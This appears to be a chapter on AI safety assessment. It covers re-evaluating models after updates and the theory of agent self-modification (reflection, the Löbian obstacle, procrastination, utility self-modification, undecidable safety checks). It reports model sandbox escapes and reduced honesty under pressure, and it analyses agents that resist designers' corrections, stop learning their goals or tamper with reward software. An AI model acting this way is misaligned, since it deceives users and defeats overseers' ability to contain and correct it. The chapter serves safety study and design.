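Successive versions of a commercial model can differ greatly. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) describes controlled tests in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that should keep a program from affecting anything outside it. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and Mythos 5 escaped in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

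Applying the old figure to the new model would have overestimated the rate more than twelvefold. The new rate is still high for an agent that meets many such opportunities. If each opportunity carried an independent 3.1% chance, Mythos 5.2 would have a 96% chance of stepping outside at least once in 100 opportunities.

The improvement is in the model's own conduct, and the worst-conduct judgement may have become less favourable, because Kovacs also reports that Mythos 5.2 is better at finding security flaws. A list of what Mythos 5 could do would probably leave out some of what its successor can do. Even a worst-conduct judgement therefore needs a new list after an update that adds abilities.

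Other behaviours do not necessarily improve at the same time. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which came out between the two, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, more often going along with instructions to assert things it knew to be false. An assessor would also have to judge Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 separately because their safeguards differ. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

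### When to judge again

Some changes are obvious, such as a new version or a new permission. Others appear only in records of the agent's actions, so someone has to check those records. Until a new judgement is ready, operators can add a safety margin suited to the kind of change.

| Sign | What may now be wrong | Margin in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| A new version, instruction or tool | The failure rate and the list of actions | Give the new version a small share of the work |
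| Runs longer than any in the tests | The total risk | Stop or restart runs at the tested length |
| Inputs unlike those in the tests | The failure rate | Require approval, or switch to the fallback |
| A next state outside the predicted range | The bounds on the disturbance | Assume a stronger disturbance |
| An accident that broke no rule | The list of failures | Withdraw the permission involved |

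Operators can limit the damage by giving an updated program only a small share of the work while they gather evidence. Suppose the server program receives 10,000 stop requests a day, and a bad update makes it ignore 5% of them. If the operators install the update on every server, the program ignores about 500 requests on the first day. If they install it on 1% of the servers, it ignores about five, which is enough to reveal the problem.

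A margin covers only changes up to the size engineers planned for. If they allow for brakes 20% weaker than the specified 6 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s will start braking 41.7 m from the wall instead of 33.3 m. With the worn brakes from the earlier example, which manage 4.5 m/s², the car needs 44.4 m and still hits the wall. For the robot on the waxed floor, no margin is enough, because it can slide two cells for every one it moves back. It has to stay out of the corridor until someone removes the wax or puts up a rail.

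## Self-modification and trust in a later self

An agent with access to its own code can change itself without waiting for its developers to retrain it. *Self-modification* is any change an agent makes to its own program, goals or successors, and it can replace the policy that an own-conduct judgement relied on. Suppose the server program has written a faster version of itself and must decide whether to hand over to it. Handing over would require *self-trust*, which is reliance on the judgements or actions of its later self. Philosophers had already asked when people may rely on their own later opinions, and some of their answers also apply to programs.

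### Adopting tomorrow's opinion today

In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the *reflection principle*. If $P_{\text{now}}$ and $P_{\text{later}}$ are a person's present and later degrees of belief, then for any claim $A$,

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(A \mid P_{\text{later}}(A) = x\big) = x.$$

Someone who learns that she will later be 90% sure it will rain tomorrow should be 90% sure of it now. If she thinks the evening forecast is equally likely to leave her 90% sure or 30% sure, she should now be 60% sure. Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* describes this as treating one's future selves as experts.

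The principle is sensible if the later self will know everything the present self knows and more. But if someone has just swallowed a drug that will convince him by tomorrow that he can fly, he should not start believing it today. Someone who remembers tonight's dinner also has no reason to become unsure what she ate merely because she will have forgotten it in a year. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses and the Sirens.

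The traditional defence of the principle relies on bets. Suppose the drugged man is 1% sure today that he can fly and will be 99% sure tomorrow. Today he will sell, for 2p, a ticket that pays £1 if he can fly. Tomorrow he will buy it back for 98p. He loses 96p whether or not he can fly. Briggs notes that a similar argument supports the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, so philosophers who reject this argument may have to reject the similar one too. To avoid this, Briggs distinguishes losses that reveal incoherent beliefs from losses that reveal self-doubt. The man's beliefs today are reasonable and he is right to doubt tomorrow's, so he needs a friend to stop him from betting.

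Van Fraassen later weakened the principle, so that a present opinion only has to lie within the range of opinions the person might come to hold. *Sleeping Beauty and the Forgetful Bayesian* shows that this requires little in cases of forgetting, because someone who has forgotten everything relevant may have a completely vague opinion, covering every probability from 0 to 1, and any present opinion lies within that range. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, keeps the original principle for favourable changes such as learning and adds a new one for unfavourable changes such as forgetting. Beardman, in *A non-factualist defense of the reflection principle*, accepts the general view that imperfect reasoners need not treat their later selves as authorities, and instead reads the principle as a claim about what it means to declare a belief.

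Whichever repair one prefers, someone has to decide beforehand, by their present standards, whether a change is learning or damage. The drugged man can't be relied on to judge this afterward, because he may well regard the drug as a source of insight. The server program has to judge its rewrite in the same way.

### Why an agent cannot approve its own copy

A very cautious agent might accept only changes that it can prove safe. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes such an agent. The agent has a fallback policy and an untrusted component that suggests other actions. Each suggestion must come with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and uses the fallback if the proof is invalid, much as a shield does when an action fails its test. The proofs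 use a formal system $T$, a fixed set of axioms and rules such as the standard axioms of set theory.

Now suppose the suggestion is to install a successor of the same design, which also uses $T$. To approve it, the agent would reason as follows:

1. The successor will take only its own fallback action or an action that $T$ proves to be at least as good.
2. Whatever $T$ proves is true.
3. So the successor will do at least as well as its fallback.
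4. The successor's fallback is at least as good as mine, so installing the successor is at least as good as my fallback.

The second step is a problem because the agent needs $T$ itself to prove $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ for every relevant statement $\varphi$, where $\Box\varphi$ means "$T$ proves $\varphi$". If $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", this amounts to proving that $T$ is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

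Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 covers every other statement too. If $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, then $T$ already proves $\varphi$. The proof uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself, built so that $T$ proves $L$ equivalent to $\Box L \to \varphi$:

1. If $T$ proves $L$, it also proves $\Box L \to \varphi$. It can verify its own proof of $L$, so it proves $\Box L$ as well, and therefore $\varphi$. $T$ can carry out this whole argument, so it proves $\Box L \to \Box\varphi$.
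2. By assumption $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, so it proves $\Box L \to \varphi$.
3. That statement is equivalent to $L$, so $T$ proves $L$, and hence $\Box L$.
4. From $\Box L$ and step 2, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

If $T$ could prove that all its own theorems are true, it would prove everything, including that every action is at least as good as the successor's fallback. The agent would then approve any action. If $T$ is consistent, the agent cannot justify installing even an exact copy of itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle* in 2013.

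Fallenstein and Soares show that this problem also affects the *Gödel machine*, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it has proved that doing so is useful. The machine cannot rule out that its own proof system is inconsistent. If the system is inconsistent and the machine carries on as it is, a false proof might happen to lead it to the best possible policy. The machine therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

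The obstacle arises only when the old version has to trust the successor's proofs before seeing them. Once the successor has found a proof, the old version can check it and accept the conclusion. Checking a proof usually takes much less work than finding one, so the pair could still work faster than the old version alone, but the old version would have to keep running to check each new proof.

The agent also usually can't avoid the problem by predicting each of its successor's actions. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, sets out the *Vingean principle* that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent therefore has to rely on general properties of the successor, such as the rule the successor uses to accept actions.

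### The button that nobody presses

Giving the agent the trust it lacks creates a different problem. Suppose its only goal is that someone presses a button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that trusts its later reasoning and so expects that, if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will still be pressed later. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it doesn't need to press it now. The same argument works at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

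This is the *procrastination paradox*. Professor Procrastinate's failure was foreseeable, but here each version of the agent has what looks like a proof that a later version will press the button. An agent that uses ordinary set theory cannot complete the argument, because it cannot trust its successor's proofs, so it presses the button itself. Any solution to the Löbian obstacle has to avoid reintroducing the paradox.

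The paradox also arises without proofs. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reproduces it with an imaginary device that gives probabilities for what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. Let $b_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ or a later agent presses the button. Agent $i$ must press it if $b_{i+1}$ is below 1, and may do anything otherwise. If some $b_i$ were below 1, then $b_{i+1}$ would be too, so agent $i$ would have to press the button, which would make $b_i$ equal to 1, a contradiction. Every $b_i$ must therefore be 1. But then every agent is free to do nothing, so they can all consistently be certain that somebody will press the button even though nobody does.

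A deadline prevents this outcome, since the last agent has nobody to leave the task to. Impatience also prevents it, because if pressing the button after $t$ steps is worth $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1, then pressing it now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most $\gamma$. One commenter on that post finds the paradox hard to take seriously because it needs an infinite future. Another replies that people see at once that the button has to be pressed now, so a theory that allows endless waiting doesn't capture how people reason.

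The paradox matters for safety when an agent has to do something rather than avoid something. If the server program has to repair a damaged halting process "at some point", each version could leave the repair to the next, so its operators should set a deadline for the repair.

### What each way round gives up

Researchers say that a property *tiles* if an agent with that property has no motive to change it, so that it repeats from one version to the next like tiles on a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that in a purely logical setting, an agent can trust its successors only if it can prove that whatever they conclude will be true. Löb's theorem rules out such a proof when the successor uses the same system as the agent, so the simplest solution is to give the successor a weaker one. Let $T_0$ be ordinary set theory, and let each $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus the assumption that whatever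 $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, and so on down to $T_0$, so this method can justify only seven rewrites.

Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of systems in which each one can prove the next one reliable, so the agent can keep rewriting itself. The guarantee covers only statements of the form "for every time $t$, such-and-such holds up to $t$", where a computer could check each case. For example, it covers "The program never deletes the last backup" if the surroundings are computable, but not "Somebody will eventually press the button". The method therefore suits safety requirements better than tasks without a deadline.

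In 2013, Paul Christiano and others proposed a system that uses probability instead of proof and assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. It avoids the Löbian obstacle but, according to Fallenstein and Soares, is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as the systems based on proofs.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes *logical inductors*, programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and keep revising them. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. A program is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. A program's future output is a mathematical fact, so a logical inductor can assign probabilities to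 statements about its own future probabilities.

*Logical Induction* (2016) shows that, in the long run, a logical inductor's present probability for a statement matches the probability it expects to have later. This resembles the reflection principle, but it is too weak to count as trust. Suppose a program gives a statement a probability of 50% and expects its later self to be certain the statement is false if it is true, and certain it is true if it is false. The probability it expects to have later is also 50%, even though it expects its later self to be wrong either way.

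Trust requires more. If the program learned that its later self would give a statement a probability above $p$, it should now give that statement at least $p$ as well. But even a good reasoner has to break this rule for some sentences, such as "My later self will give this sentence a probability below 80%." Anyone who learns that the later probability is above 80% knows that the sentence is false. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore blur the threshold. For a statement $\varphi$, they prove that

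$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big[\mathbf{1}(\varphi)\, g(P_{\text{later}}(\varphi))\big] \;\gtrsim\; p\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big[g(P_{\text{later}}(\varphi))\big].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}(\varphi)$ is 1 if $\varphi$ is true and 0 otherwise, and $g$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a narrow interval starting at $p$ instead of jumping. The symbol $\gtrsim$ means that any shortfall disappears in the long run. The program cannot exploit sentences like the one about 80% without exact access to its later probabilities.

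Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the program's long-run results may take a very long time to appear and that it uses its computing resources inefficiently. A logical inductor also makes no decisions. It can come to trust its later opinions, but the server program has to decide whether to trust its successor's future actions.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study decisions directly. They say an agent trusts a later self if it would not prefer to modify that self, given the chance. They consider agents that follow *updateless decision theory*, meaning that they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they are in. If such an agent chooses its whole policy at once, and its surroundings reward only outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for every policy that involves self-modification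 there is one that behaves identically without it. But the agent isn't really trusting a later self in this case, because a single calculation has settled everything in advance.

An agent that makes its choices one at a time may have good reason to modify itself. Suppose an experimenter asks it to choose a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other choice was green with probability $q$, then green is worth $10q$ and red is worth $5(1-q)$, so it chooses red whenever $q$ is below one third. An agent that expects itself to choose red therefore does, which makes its prediction come true, like the pessimistic prediction of the robot on the railway crossing. It would earn more if it rewrote itself to choose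 green. Demski and colleagues can rule out such cases by assuming that the agent's separate choices fit together, but they call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and regard their results as preliminary sketches.

### By whose goals to judge a change

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) sets proof systems aside and compares three ways an agent might value the future. In its model, every action also determines the policy or utility function the agent will have at the next step.

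A *hedonistic* agent judges each later situation by the goals it will have then. An *ignorant* agent judges by its present goals and assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions, even if it modifies itself. A *realistic* agent also judges by its present goals, but expects that if it modifies its policy, the modified policy will choose its later actions.

Suppose the server program scores 0.8 a day, on a scale from 0 to 1, for backing up databases, and values each day at 0.9 times the day before. It could change its scoring rule so that every day scores 1, and it would then stop making backups.

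| Agent | Value of keeping its goals | Value of changing them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Changes them |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 | Keeps them |

The hedonistic agent gets the highest possible total, $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The ignorant agent sees no difference because it expects to keep making backups either way. The realistic agent counts today's backups and nothing afterwards.

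Everitt and colleagues prove that these results hold in general. A hedonistic agent acts optimally by giving itself a utility function that is always at its maximum. In the worst case, it would then act only to survive and keep receiving its scores. An ignorant agent may accidentally ruin itself, as a Mars rover might by driving into a rock that damages its computer. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by its original goals in the situations it actually reaches. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function.

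The earlier paper *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar conclusion for agents that modify themselves only for a strict improvement. That rule alone would keep even an ignorant agent from making the change in the table, because the agent expects no gain from it. Everitt and colleagues' theorem holds without that rule, so a realistic agent may also make neutral changes, such as a rewrite that runs faster but acts the same.

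A realistic agent plans like a sophisticated chooser, who works out what a later self will want before relying on that self. All three agents predict their own future conduct, but the ignorant agent bases its prediction on the wrong policy.

The proof assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it and how, and that modifying itself does not affect what it observes. The proof also does not rule out an agent tampering with its surroundings. A realistic chess program would not rewrite its goal, but it might rewrite the chessboard software so that it receives rewards for games it has not won.

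"Harmless" also means harmless by the agent's original goals. If its designers got those goals wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If it is meant to learn its goals over time, it may modify itself to stop learning and so keep its present goals. It may also remove a built-in habit of trying unfamiliar actions, since these usually lower its expected score. A server program whose goals gave no weight to its halting process would pass that omission on to every successor.

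### Why no program can check every modified agent

An attacker could overwrite the five utilities of Nayebi's corrigible agent, and the altered agent might then be any program. Nayebi proves that no program can correctly assess every such agent before it runs.

His proof builds on the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case. For any program $P$, one can build an agent that runs $P$ internally, does nothing else while $P$ runs, and disables its off switch if $P$ stops. This agent eventually misbehaves if and only if $P$ stops. A program that could determine, for every agent, whether it will ever misbehave would therefore solve the halting problem. Nayebi adds that no oversight method of finite logical power, such as a debate between AI systems, can certify safety for all agents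 without a time limit.

The difficulty disappears with a limit of $H$ steps, because the assessor can simulate the agent for $H$ steps and it does not matter whether $P$ would have stopped later. Each step must also have a time limit, or the agent could spend forever on one. Nayebi calls short horizons a "decidable island". He states that a randomised check takes time that grows only polynomially with the length of the agent's description, and that the check can be designed to reveal only the verdict, so a company would not have to disclose its model's parameters.

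His definition of safety over $H$ steps requires the probability of misbehaviour to be exactly zero. A single simulation can establish this if neither the agent nor its surroundings involve chance. Otherwise, sampling can't establish that the probability is zero. For example, if an agent guesses a 20-digit number at random and disables its switch if the guess is right, a million simulated runs would almost certainly show nothing wrong. In general, no known fast method can distinguish a tiny probability from zero, so the assessor has to accept a tolerance, as in the $3/n$ rule. The agent might also misbehave at step $H+1$, so the assessor has to repeat the check from the agent's new state before the $H$ steps run out.

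Nayebi's theorem concerns a single method that must work for every agent, so it does not show that the server program, or any other particular agent, is impossible to assess. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that only adds numbers and prints the total will never delete a database. An assessor may also find a proof for a particular complicated program, but the theorem does not guarantee that one exists or that anyone will find it.

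Real computers also have finite memory. A program that runs without outside input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so in principle one could find out which by watching it. This doesn't help in practice, because one gigabyte of memory has about $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible states.

Good predictions are possible even when certainty is impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if an efficient process lists programs that never stop, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability near zero to each program stopping within any computable number of steps. An assessor who has studied many similar agents may likewise predict the next one well. The prediction is less reliable if an attacker, or the agent itself, chose the modification to make the prediction fail.

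Nayebi lists three practical responses: restricting which agents people may run, accepting statistical guarantees, and relying on layers of detection and response. He thinks people are unlikely to accept restrictions on agents in general and prefers the other two. But operators can restrict their own agent, for instance by putting a shield between it and the database. They then need a proof only for the shield.

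### Every program the agent could become

An assessor who assumes the worst conduct does not have to ask whether the agent's later self will keep its goals or reason soundly, but the judgement must cover every program the agent could turn itself into. One megabyte of memory can hold any of $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ programs, counting only those that fill it.

The assessor examines the machine's connections and permissions instead of each program it could run, because all of those programs act through the same machine. If the machine can delete the last copy of a database, at least one of the programs would do so. If that copy is on a disk that physically cannot be overwritten, none of them can erase it by sending commands.

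Self-modification makes this judgement stricter wherever the agent's own software had set the limit. The assessor can no longer rely on a rule in the server program's code against issuing more than ten commands a second, since the program could delete it. The assessor also cannot rely on the program's present inability to find a flaw in the company's firewall, because a rewritten version might find one. If the program can copy itself to other machines, the assessor has to examine those as well.

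The Vingean principle limits worst-conduct judgements too. The assessor doesn't have to predict what a more capable successor will choose, but still has to know what it could do. The assessor might overlook an attack the successor would discover. The disk is safer than the firewall in this respect because fewer clever ideas could defeat it.

Operators can also let the program write new versions of itself without letting it install them. A separate computer that the program cannot alter would hold the installed version and replace it only after the operators had tested the new one. The operators can then assess a self-modification like any other update. This slows improvement. If the program writes a new version every hour and each test takes a day, the operators can test only one version in 24.
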